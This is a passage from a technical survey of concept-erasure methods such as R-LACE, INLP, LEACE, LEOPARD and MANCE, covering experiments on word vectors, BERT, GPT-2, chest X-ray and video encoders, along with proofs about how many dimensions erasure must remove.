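The R-LACE paper's formula for the Fantope sets the trace to K, even in the corrected version, but the trace of a projection P that deletes K of d dimensions must be d−K. This is because a projection's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, equals the number of dimensions it keeps. Vu and colleagues confirm the general rule that the hull of rank-r projections contains matrices with trace r. With d = 300 and K = 1, anyone who applied the printed constraint to P would keep one dimension and delete 299.

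This does not seem to have affected the experiments. In a check with K = 6, six eigenvalues of the optimised matrix were close to 1 and the rest were close to 0, which suggests that this matrix projects onto the deleted directions and that the edit is I minus the matrix. The edited word vectors also kept almost all their meaning, which would be impossible with only one dimension left.

### Gender in word vectors

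The first experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and tried every rank K from 1 to 20, running each method ten times. Removing one dimension with R-LACE brought a linear classifier close to chance, but nonlinear classifiers still exceeded 90% accuracy. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed deleting the principal components of the differences between hand-picked word pairs. Deleting up to ten of these components hardly affected the linear classifier.

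The single deletion did little harm to the vectors. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.399 to 0.392, and for 15 randomly chosen words, only 2 of the 45 nearest neighbours changed. On three word-association tests of gender stereotypes, the scores fell from between 1.57 and 1.69 to about 0.8 and were no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Gender in BERT

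BERT was a harder test than the word vectors because its gender labels came from annotations of people's biographies rather than from a single direction. Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by one vector from BERT's last layer, erased gender, and trained new linear classifiers to predict gender and profession. They did this with the original BERT, with frozen weights, and with a version they had fine-tuned to predict professions. Always guessing the larger gender group gives 53.52% accuracy.

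| BERT version | Edit | Dimensions deleted | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 0 | 99.84 | 79.91 |
| Frozen | R-LACE | 1 | 52.16 | 79.21 |
| Frozen | R-LACE | 50 | 53.24 | 76.73 |
| Frozen | INLP | 1 | 99.30 | 79.58 |
| Frozen | INLP | 50 | 51.95 | 71.27 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 0 | 85.42 | 84.71 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 1 | 53.61 | 83.42 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 100 | 53.87 | 80.93 |
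| Fine-tuned | INLP | 1 | 96.30 | 85.41 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP | 100 | 62.76 | 83.74 |

In the frozen model, R-LACE deleted one direction to prevent a linear classifier from predicting gender, which lowered profession accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Deleting the other 49 directions lowered it by another 2.5 points, although no linearly usable gender information remained. INLP needed many deletions because its probe directions differ from the centroid difference, and after 50 deletions profession accuracy had fallen by 8.6 points. INLP may lower accuracy more at the same removed rank because it keeps choosing directions that predict gender, which is correlated with profession in these biographies. Once R-LACE has erased gender, its loss depends little on which other directions it deletes.

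The table's 85.42% accuracy for predicting gender from the fine-tuned model's unedited vectors looks too low. Accuracy rises to 96.30% after one round of INLP, but deleting a dimension cannot make gender easier to predict linearly. The classifier for the unedited vectors had probably not finished training, so R-LACE likely lowers accuracy by more than the table shows.

Deleting more dimensions may have had one benefit. For each profession, the researchers measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified the profession of men than of women, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the profession. In the frozen model, the correlation was 0.840 before editing, 0.463 after R-LACE deleted one dimension, 0.426 after it deleted 50, and 0.338 after INLP deleted 50. The average size of the gap did not shrink further with more deletions. It fell from 0.029 to 0.020 after R-LACE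 deleted one dimension, to 0.021 after it deleted 50, and to 0.022 after INLP deleted 50. These gaps compare men and women within a profession, whereas the projection hides gender from linear classifiers only across the dataset as a whole.

A similar experiment in *LEACE* shows how much the gap also depends on the classifier. Erasure reduced the average gap for a profession classifier from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

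### One direction in images and in GPT-2

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE directly to the pixels of face photographs, which they shrank to 50 by 50 and converted to greyscale, giving 2,500 dimensions. They erased six concepts in separate runs, including glasses, smiles and beards. Each time, deleting one dimension brought a linear classifier to within one percentage point of the majority rate. When the concept was sunglasses, the edit sometimes put sunglasses on everyone, which prevents a linear classifier from telling the faces apart just as removing all the sunglasses would.

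The LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* reports the same contrast in an independent test on GPT-2, which erased gender about halfway through the model's 48 layers. Deleting one classifier direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 95% to 90%, while deleting one R-LACE direction lowered it to about 50%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

Deleting the classifier's direction barely changed what GPT-2 wrote. After the R-LACE direction was deleted, GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. This change alone does not show that GPT-2 uses that direction specifically for gender. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, the R-LACE direction had very large activations, and deleting it impaired the model on all topics.

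INLP and R-LACE's first author wrote in a comment under the post that the result had surprised the researchers too, and that the R-LACE paper began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal. It was reasonable to expect INLP to be optimal, because the same approach works for some other objectives. For example, deleting the directions that explain the most variance reduces explained variance as much as possible, but the same does not hold for classification.

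### Ranks from 1 to 100

The corrected R-LACE paper credits *LEACE* with proving that one dimension is enough. Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE on BERT's representations of the biographies. They ran INLP and R-LACE with 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 50, 64 and 100 dimensions deleted, and plotted the accuracy of gender prediction against the mean squared distance that each edit moved the vectors. LEACE had only one rank to test, because the two-class label fixed its removed rank at one.

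INLP and R-LACE both changed the representations more as they removed more dimensions. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit, though R-LACE came closer than INLP, which fell well short. LEACE was also about 100 times faster because it only computes means and covariances.

If limited to removing one direction, LEACE and an exact solution of the R-LACE game would remove the same one, so a new unregularised linear classifier could recover equally little about gender after either. The small difference in gender accuracy probably comes from R-LACE's approximate search. The researchers chose the eight ranks in the comparison, so the R-LACE curve is not evidence that gender occupies up to 100 dimensions.

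### Training the network against an adversary

R-LACE edits the vectors of a trained network. An older approach, adversarial training, trains the network itself to produce representations from which an adversary cannot predict the concept. This approach doesn't involve choosing a rank to remove, and its guarantees are much weaker.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested adversarial erasure on tweets. Its network had an encoder that turned each tweet into a vector, a classifier for the main task, and an adversary trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the vector. A gradient-reversal layer passed the vectors to the adversary unchanged but flipped the sign of the gradients going back to the encoder. Each training step therefore updated the adversary to predict the attribute better and the encoder to make that prediction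 harder.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which is chance on their balanced data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. In one run, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, while an attacker with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, attackers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% when the network was trained without an adversary. Larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversary's loss and groups of several adversaries helped, but none removed all the information.

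Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of this result in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* (2019). When the task was detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, they found that the attacker did poorly on new samples, even from the same source, apparently because it had learned correlations peculiar to the original data. Elazar and Goldberg had reported 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets, but for an attacker predicting race in a different task, sentiment prediction.

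Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while training it against an adversary that predicted gender. The adversary's accuracy always ended below 55%, but new classifiers trained on the finished representations predicted gender with 99.40% accuracy when the adversary had been linear and 98.01% when it had been a small neural network. The encoder had learned to defeat the adversary it trained with, which is easier than defeating any classifier trained afterward. Deleting a dimension, by contrast, makes it unavailable to every later classifier.

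## What equal class means leave behind

The dimensions an edit keeps can still contain information about the concept. Linear guardedness covers only linear predictors and convex losses, so nonlinear probes, classifiers that apply a threshold, and people who know something else about the input can often still recover the label.

### Thresholds and rankings

Suppose the representation is a single number and two classes are equally common. Every member of class A is at 0, while members of class B are at −1 with probability 0.9 and at 9 with probability 0.1. Both classes have a mean of 0, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the cross-covariance has rank zero and LEACE leaves the data unchanged. Yet a classifier that assigns everything below −0.5 to class B correctly classifies all of A and 90% of B, for an accuracy of 95%.

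The points at 9 explain the difference. Any linear score that puts −1 on the correct side of A puts 9 on the wrong side, nine times as far away. A convex loss penalises that large mistake enough to cancel the gains at −1, while accuracy counts it as a single mistake. Under the hinge loss, which SVMs use, the gains and the penalty can be exactly equal. This loss is 1 minus the score in the correct direction, or zero if that is negative. If a positive score means class A, the score x + 0.5 is 95% accurate, but its average hinge loss is 1, the same as for a constant score of 0. With even a small penalty on the weights, the constant score has the lower total loss.

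If the outlying points are rarer and further away, the accuracy rises. With B at −1 in 99% of cases and at 99 in the rest, the same threshold is right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy cannot reach 100%, because a threshold that separated every A from every B would also separate their means, which are equal.

The 2020 INLP paper by Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness by accuracy, so these data don't meet its definition, although they meet the one based on convex losses. INLP would not detect this failure, because its probes in the word-vector experiments were SVMs with a penalty on the weights, and such a probe gives every point in these data the same score.

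Thresholds matter for fairness because a hiring or lending system usually turns a score into a yes or a no. In the example, a rule that accepts everyone below −0.5 accepts 90% of B and nobody in A, even though the average score is the same in both groups. A bound on accuracy does limit such gaps. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a rule accepts a share s of one and a share t of the other. Anyone who guesses a person's group from the decision can be right with probability

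1/2 + |s − t|/2.

If no linear classifier can predict the group with accuracy above 1/2 + ε, then no linear decision rule can accept the two groups at rates more than 2ε apart. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this in *Log-linear Guardedness*. They state the bound as 4ε because they add the gap in acceptance rates to the gap in rejection rates.

A score can also rank one class above the other when the class means are equal. AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes, is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. In the example, a member of A has a higher value than a member of B 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard check cannot detect this. A linear probe fitted to optimality with a strictly convex loss, on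 the same data used to fit LEACE, has a constant output and therefore an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This follows from how LEACE is constructed, so it provides no evidence about other scores or new data.

### Classes that differ in spread

Now let both classes be normally distributed around zero in d dimensions, with covariance matrix I for one and 4I for the other, so the second is spread twice as widely in every direction. The means are equal, so LEACE again changes nothing, but a nonlinear classifier can tell the classes apart by the length of each vector. For d = 768, the squared lengths average 768 in one class and 3,072 in the other, with standard deviations of about 39 and 157, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

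A linear map P turns the two covariance matrices into PPᵀ and 4PPᵀ, which are equal only if P is zero. An affine edit must therefore delete all d dimensions to make the edited vectors independent of the label, although linear guardedness required deleting none. With ten dimensions left, the best classifier is still right about 93% of the time. With one dimension left, it assigns points within 1.36 of zero to the narrower class and is right 66% of the time. Even a linear classifier, which can use only one threshold on that dimension, is right 58% of the time.

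Unequal covariances do not always require so many deletions. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1 and 2 in one class and 2 and 1 in the other. Deleting either coordinate leaves one whose variance still differs between the classes. But deleting the direction (1, −1) leaves the sum of the coordinates, which has variance 3 in both classes, so one deletion makes the classes indistinguishable.

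For two normal classes with equal means, let Δ be the difference between their covariance matrices. A linear edit P removes all information about the class exactly when PΔPᵀ = 0. A direction in which one class has more variance can survive only in combination with a direction in which that class has less, so that the differences cancel. The smallest rank that must be removed is therefore the number of positive eigenvalues of Δ or the number of negative ones, whichever is larger. In the example above, with covariances I and 4I, all d eigenvalues have the same sign, so all d dimensions must be removed.

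Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) found a similar jump for finite sets of points. They first tried only to stop a hyperplane from separating two classes perfectly, a much weaker goal than linear guardedness. If the data contain every combination of the labels and the points are in general position, a single projection can do this for one property while keeping every other property separable. They then allowed a more flexible classifier, which covers one class with one convex region and the other with two. For some datasets, projections that preserve the other properties must remove all but two dimensions to stop this classifier from separating the classes.

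### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger introduced, tries to make the entire distribution of the edited vectors the same in every class. It searches for an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. For vectors a and a′ drawn from one class, and b and b′ from another,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

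Here k is a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The distance is positive if vectors are on average more similar within classes than between them. With the Gaussian similarity that LEOPARD uses, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and LEOPARD searches for the projection by gradient descent, then rounds the result to an exact projection.

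Class means can still differ when the MMD on a finite sample is small. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore recommend a two-stage version of LEOPARD, which first deletes the k−1 dimensions that an orthogonal form of LEACE would delete and then runs plain LEOPARD on the rest. In 300-dimensional word vectors labelled as masculine, feminine or neutral, they removed 175 dimensions with each version. A small neural network then distinguished masculine from feminine words with 65.6% accuracy after plain LEOPARD and 51.8% after the two-stage version. After LEACE alone, which removed two dimensions, the accuracy was 96.3%.

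The next table shows the results of using the two-stage version to erase gender from BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies and race from 300-dimensional representations of tweets. The race labels record whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. New nonlinear classifiers predicted the erased concept and a task label, which was profession for the biographies and sentiment for the tweets. Always guessing the more common class gives 53.5% accuracy for gender and 50% for race.

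| Data | Edit | Dimensions removed | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 0 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Biographies | LEACE | 1 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| Biographies | LEOPARD | 268 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| Biographies | LEOPARD | 518 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| Biographies | LEOPARD | 718 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Tweets | None | 0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| Tweets | LEACE | 1 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| Tweets | LEOPARD | 150 | 80.4 | 74.7 |
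| Tweets | LEOPARD | 250 | 67.6 | 71.8 |
| Tweets | LEOPARD | 285 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

Hiding gender from this kind of classifier required deleting hundreds of dimensions, which also removed much of the information about profession, whereas linear guardedness required deleting only one and removed almost none of it. Hundreds may not be necessary, since gradient descent may miss a better projection. But the results for tweets suggest that projection itself is part of the problem. Two older methods, FaRM and KRaM, train neural networks to edit the vectors, and each lowered race accuracy to 53.7% while sentiment accuracy stayed at 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both measures after deleting 285 of the 300 dimensions. On the biographies, however, LEOPARD retained far higher profession accuracy than FaRM (55.6%) and KRaM (51.4%) at a similar level of gender accuracy.

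### Edits that follow a nonlinear probe

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines a few deletions with edits that differ from vector to vector. Its strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariance matrices differ most. For a two-class label, these steps together remove at most three dimensions.

The rest of the method is nonlinear. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept and calculates, for each vector, the direction that would change the prediction fastest. Moving freely in that direction could produce a vector unlike any that the model normally computes. MANCE therefore finds each vector's nearest unedited neighbours and moves it only along their leading principal components. It limits each step to a fraction of the distance to the neighbours and retrains the network every eight rounds. Like Free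 Form LEACE, the whole edit has no removed rank.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each of the 39 combinations, they measured how far a new neural network's accuracy in predicting the erased concept exceeded the majority rate. They also limited how much an edit could lower accuracy on a control label, such as profession when the concept was gender. With a limit of three percentage points, LEACE left the network 18.6 points above the majority rate on average. Deleting the two covariance directions as well reduced this to 8.9 points, and MANCE++ reduced it to about zero in the 37 combinations where it stayed within the limit.

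Restricting movement to the neighbours' directions appears to matter. A version without this restriction left an average of 9.8 points and met the limit in only 30 combinations. For sycophancy, Avitan and colleagues report that linear methods had already solved the problem, so the amount of nonlinear leakage depends on the concept. The comparison somewhat favours iterative methods, because the researchers used test results to pick each method's best round, whereas LEACE produces only one edit.

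The results also depend on the network that tests for leakage. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) showed that protection against one nonlinear classifier can transfer poorly to others. They converted word vectors into 1,024 nonlinear features and deleted one direction in that larger space, using the adversarial game from R-LACE. A neural network then learned to produce ordinary word vectors whose nonlinear features matched the edited ones. They repeated this with seven kernels, the similarity measures that determine the features.

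A classifier that used the same kernel as the edit predicted gender with an average accuracy of 49% to 75%, depending on the kernel. With a polynomial kernel that had different settings, accuracy was 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% after each of the seven edits. MANCE retrains its probe repeatedly and does much better against a newly trained network, but a probe with a different architecture or more training might still detect the concept.

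### A classifier stacked on edited vectors

An adversary can get around a linear guarantee with just two linear classifiers if the second receives the labels that the first predicts.

Place four equally common clusters at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The concept has one value in the clusters where the coordinates have the same sign and the other value where the signs differ. Both centroids are at the origin, so the data are linearly guarded. Now train a classifier to predict which of the four clusters a point belongs to. It can compute the scores

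x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂

and choose the label with the highest score, which is always correct. A second linear classifier can assign the first and third labels to one value of the concept and the other two labels to the other value, and it recovers the concept perfectly.

The four scores do not reveal the concept to a linear classifier, because they are linear functions of the guarded vector. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it reveals the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues used an example of this kind to correct an assumption in earlier work, including their own, that the predictions of a linear output layer on guarded vectors could not reveal the concept. The same reasoning had seemed to apply to a language model's output layer, which chooses among thousands of words. The researchers generalised the example to any data that hyperplanes divide into regions,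 as long as every point in a region has the same value of the concept.

They also proved that a classifier with only two labels cannot leak a two-valued concept in this way, but their proof relies on a version of guardedness for classifiers that threshold their scores, which equal centroids do not guarantee. In the example with points at 0, −1 and 9, a single two-label classifier reveals most of the concept.

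To test the idea on BERT's representations of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues first erased gender with R-LACE. The predictions of ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions then revealed little about gender. Next, they trained pairs of classifiers together, so that the first would learn whatever labels best helped the second to predict gender. With four to eight labels, the second classifier could recover almost all the gender information. A determined adversary could therefore recover gender this way, but a classifier trained to predict professions need not divide the vectors in such a revealing way.

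### Leakage within subgroups

Knowing something else about an input can also make the erased concept predictable again. For example, gender can be guarded across all professions but still predictable among nurses. He and colleagues showed that when the concept is correlated with the task, the representation can't stay useful without this leakage.

The main example is a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If a linear score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, and contains no further information about tubes, it averages 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for patients without. Linear guardedness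 requires these averages to be equal. If the edited score is to keep the same gap between diagnoses, it must be 0.77 lower on average for patients with tubes than for patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis. The edited score therefore contains information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, which the original score did not.

The general argument splits the covariance between representation and concept into two parts. Let Z be 0 or 1, and let two subgroups make up shares 1 − q and q of the data. In subgroup g, let C_g be the covariance of X with Z, ν_g the mean representation and ρ_g the share of inputs with Z = 1. Then

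Σ_XZ = (1 − q)C₀ + qC₁ + q(1 − q)(ν₁ − ν₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The last term comes from the correlation between the concept and the task. Overall guardedness makes the left side zero. If the subgroups still have different means and different values of ρ, the last term is not zero, so C₀ and C₁ cannot both be zero. An edit can therefore guard the concept both overall and within the subgroups only if it also removes the linear difference between the subgroups.

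He and colleagues measured the effect with vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. An attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis tried to tell which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes. The attacker's AUROC was 0.870 on the original vectors and 0.771 after LEACE. LEACE also reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and it made the condition harder to detect in patients with tubes than in patients without them. The AUROC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because the network could still use nonlinear information about the diagnosis.

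He and colleagues proposed task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which sets C₀ and C₁ to zero and keeps the last term. It deliberately gives up overall guardedness, since anyone who learns the diagnosis can already guess a good deal about tubes. The linear classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.865, while the attacker's was 0.767, about the same as after LEACE. Much of the information the attacker still used was nonlinear, which neither method removes. To isolate the linear part, they fitted both edits on the vectors they planned to share. A logistic regression then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

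Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE preserved more of the task than LEACE when the two attributes were strongly correlated. When they were nearly uncorrelated, it did very slightly worse, which He and colleagues attribute to the extra dimension TC-LEACE can remove.

They also tested a method that uses each input's true label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without tubes. A neural network given the diagnosis had an AUROC between 0.066 and 0.142 higher on the edited vectors than on the originals, depending on which model produced the vectors. Like Oracle LEACE, the method can add information about the label to the vectors it edits.

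Making the representation fully independent of the concept would not solve the problem of subgroups either. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent fair coin flips, and the representation records only whether they agree. The representation alone contains no information about the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the concept exactly.

### The rank for several subgroups

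The number of dimensions that subgroup guardedness requires follows from the same argument as the k−1 bound. Suppose there are m subgroups and the concept has k classes. Within subgroup g, the cross-covariance matrix C_g has a rank of at most k−1. An edit guards the concept inside every subgroup exactly when

PC₁ = PC₂ = … = PC_m = 0.

The null space of P must therefore contain the columns of all m matrices. The minimum number of dimensions removed is the rank of the matrix formed by placing these matrices side by side, which is at most min(d, m(k−1)). TC-LEACE handles two subgroups and two classes, so it removes at most two dimensions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in each of ten languages, the limit is 170, compared with 17 for the tags overall.

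Whether the rank reaches the limit depends on how the concept's directions vary between subgroups. Suppose nurses and doctors are equally common, and each profession has as many women as men. If the difference between the gender centroids is (1, 0) in both professions, one deletion guards gender in both. If it is (1, 0) among nurses and (0, 1) among doctors, the overall difference is (½, ½). Deleting that direction orthogonally guards gender overall, but it leaves a difference of (½, −½) among nurses and (−½, ½) among doctors, so a second deletion is needed. If the differences are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel overall. LEACE then removes nothing, although a linear classifier can predict gender within each profession and one deletion would prevent this.

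Guarding the concept within subgroups is cheaper than guarding every combination of subgroup and class. There are mk combinations, which can require removing

mk − 1 = m(k−1) + (m−1)

dimensions. The additional m−1 dimensions separate the means of the subgroups, and they are often what makes the representation useful for the task. With two subgroups and two classes, guarding the concept both overall and within subgroups can take three dimensions, the same as guarding the four-way combination. This is the conflict that He and colleagues identified, since the third dimension is the linear difference between the subgroups.

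Each subgroup also has less data than the whole, so estimates of its directions are less reliable. In the X-ray experiment, only about 100 of the images used to fit the edit showed a tube without a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE estimated a direction in 768 dimensions from those images, and a linear attacker did slightly better in that subgroup after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

### The case for staying linear

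Linear erasure is proven to work against every linear predictor, while LEOPARD and MANCE have no comparable guarantee. They can make a concept much harder to recover, but the evidence comes from tests with particular neural networks.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that erasing a concept against nonlinear predictors in general is intractable. To see why this is plausible, suppose a representation has 768 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of 50 of them. Any set of coordinates that omits one of the 50 is independent of the label. Deleting any one of the 50 would therefore erase the label completely, but someone would first have to find one. If a fraction of the labels are wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. Ordinary probes would probably fail, wrongly suggesting that the representation contains no information about the label.

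Real networks may be much simpler than this. Belrose and colleagues point to research that describes networks as storing features in linear subspaces, and suggest that erasing concepts may not require fundamentally nonlinear methods. Editing every layer, as they did for part of speech, strengthens their case, because if one layer converts a nonlinear trace of the concept into a linear one, the edit at the next layer removes it. The network could still use the trace within a layer, before the next edit, so the argument covers how networks usually work but doesn't guarantee that linear edits are enough.

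The argument is weaker when other people receive the vectors and can train any classifier on them. For these cases, He and colleagues recommend nonlinear erasure that targets leakage within subgroups, which their own method does not provide, or protections outside the representation, such as access restrictions and data-use agreements.

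## Whether the erasure rank measures a concept's dimension

Jin and colleagues object to treating the number of dimensions an erasure method deletes as the number the network uses for the concept, because the number deleted also depends on the coordinates of the vectors and on details of the method. Ravfogel and colleagues treated it this way in 2020, when they took INLP's many rounds as evidence that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used a similar count to argue that video models spread each physical quantity over tens of dimensions.

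### Five meanings of "dimension"

Jin and colleagues separate five quantities that people could mean by the dimension of a concept:

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Generating dimension | The hidden variables in the rule that determines the label |
| Sufficient linear dimension | The fewest weighted sums of the coordinates that keep everything the representation reveals about the label |
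| Cross-covariance rank | The dimensions that the columns of Σ_XZ span |
| Minimum guarding rank | The smallest removed rank of any linear edit that meets a stated standard of guardedness |
| Iterative erasure count | The rounds that a method such as INLP completes before its stopping rule ends the run |

The sufficient linear dimension is the smallest r for which some d-by-r matrix B makes the label independent of X given BᵀX.

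The generating dimension and the sufficient linear dimension differ for an object's direction of motion. A single angle θ determines the direction, so the generating dimension is one. Suppose the representation is the point (cos θ, sin θ). Any weighted sum of these coordinates has the same value at two different angles, except at its maximum and minimum. Identifying the angle therefore takes two sums, so the sufficient linear dimension is two.

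The sufficient linear dimension can be smaller than the cross-covariance rank. Suppose a representation places the days of the week at seven equally spaced points on a circle. On a suitably chosen line, the seven points project to different positions, so a single coordinate identifies the day and the sufficient linear dimension is one. But the cross-covariance rank is two, because the seven centroids do not lie on a line.

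The sufficient linear dimension can also be larger than the cross-covariance rank. For the two normal classes with equal means and covariances I and 4I, the cross-covariance rank is zero, but the sufficient linear dimension is d because the best classifier uses the length of the whole vector. The minimum guarding rank is also d if the standard is full independence from the label, but it equals the cross-covariance rank if the standard is linear guardedness.

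The last two quantities differ in the shear example, where one deletion is enough but INLP takes two rounds. The number of rounds can also differ from the removed rank, since one round can delete several dimensions.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

Suppose a researcher replaces every vector x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. For example, researchers often rescale each coordinate to have a variance of one before training a probe. Any such change loses no information, and every linear predictor has an equivalent in the new coordinates. A predictor with weights w becomes one with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which gives each input the same score as before.

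The cross-covariance matrix becomes AΣ_XZ. Multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the rank, so the cross-covariance rank stays the same. The minimum guarding rank does too. If P guards the label in the old coordinates, APA⁻¹ guards it in the new ones, and

I − APA⁻¹ = A(I − P)A⁻¹,

which has the same rank as I − P. The sufficient linear dimension is also unchanged, because any sufficient set of weighted sums has an equivalent in the new coordinates.

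INLP behaves differently because it deletes the probe's weights orthogonally, and A can change which directions are perpendicular. If we run one round in the new coordinates and translate the result back, the edit is

x → x − (AᵀA)⁻¹w(wᵀx)/(wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w).

The points now move along (AᵀA)⁻¹w instead of w. If A is a rotation, AᵀA is the identity and nothing changes. If A stretches some directions more than others, the first round generally leaves different information behind, so the next probe also differs. Whitening makes (AᵀA)⁻¹ equal to Σ_XX, so INLP with a least-squares probe moves the points along σ, the correct direction.

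This matters when comparing networks. Jin and colleagues cite Roeder and colleagues' result that a broad family of models can, under certain conditions, be identified only up to an invertible linear map. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions from representations that differ by such a map, and INLP could remove a different number of dimensions from each.

### When an iterative count is invariant

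Jin and colleagues proved that an iterative count stays the same if the researcher transforms the whole procedure along with the data. Their theorem uses a matrix G, called the metric, that defines lengths and angles between weight vectors. The squared length of w is wᵀGw, which is positive unless w is zero. For a probe with one weight vector, the first round is

x → x − Gw(wᵀx)/(wᵀGw).

With G = I, this is ordinary INLP. When x becomes Ax, the metric has to become AGAᵀ. The new weights are (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so the new direction of movement is

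AGAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹w = AGw,

while wᵀx and wᵀGw keep their values. The edited vector in the new coordinates is therefore A times the edited vector in the old ones. If the next probe also finds equivalent weights, the same argument applies to the next round, and so on. The scores, the number of dimensions removed and the stopping round then all agree.

The probe finds equivalent weights in the new coordinates only if its penalty changes too. A penalty of λ‖w‖² in the old coordinates becomes λvᵀAAᵀv for weights v in the new ones, and using the ordinary penalty instead trains a different probe. After the first deletion, many weight vectors give the same scores, so the rule for choosing among them must also make equivalent choices in both coordinate systems. The usual least-squares rule chooses the shortest vector, which depends on the coordinates, so the theorem does not cover it.

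The covariance matrix of the original data is a convenient metric because it becomes AΣ_XXAᵀ when the data are transformed by A. Statisticians often shrink covariance estimates towards the identity matrix when samples are small, but the resulting estimates generally lose this property.

The theorem does not determine which metric is right. A researcher could choose G = I in the network's own coordinates, transform it correctly, and get INLP's original count in every other coordinate system. A different initial metric could give a different count that is also invariant. If the metric is the exact covariance and the probe is fit by least squares, the procedure ends at the LEACE edit, so the iteration adds no information beyond Σ_XZ.

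### A test on V-JEPA 2

Jin and colleagues tested whether coordinates matter in a real model, using V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta. They took 1,024-dimensional vectors from its layer 21 for images of hands, labelled by whether a hand was touching an object, and used 1,600 images for fitting and 200 for validation.

They applied invertible maps that stretched some directions more than others, using five maps for each ratio of largest to smallest stretch. After rescaling each coordinate to unit variance, they ran ten rounds of erasure, each deleting one direction found by a logistic probe. They then converted the vectors back to the original coordinates and trained a new probe there, so that only the erasure differed between conditions. The table shows the new probe's AUROC for detecting contact, where 0.5 is chance.

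| Largest stretch ÷ smallest | Average AUROC after ten deletions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.666 |
| 3 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.853 |
| 1,000 | 0.840 |

Stretching by a ratio of 10 raised the AUROC by 0.192 (95% interval 0.110 to 0.275). The predictions after each of twenty random rotations and reflections were almost identical to the originals, as the formula for INLP implies. When Jin and colleagues used the unshrunk covariance as the metric, the AUROC after ten deletions was 0.518 for every stretch they tried.

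A fixed penalty for the new probe could have distorted these results. In a stricter version, Jin and colleagues split the 1,600 images into three groups that shared no source videos. They fitted the edit on one group, trained a new probe on another with a penalty chosen separately for each map, and tested the probe on the third. The AUROC was 0.822 before erasure. After ten deletions, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 with a stretch ratio of 10. The AUROC after deletion was higher with stretching than without it in all 25 combinations of five maps and five ways of splitting the data.

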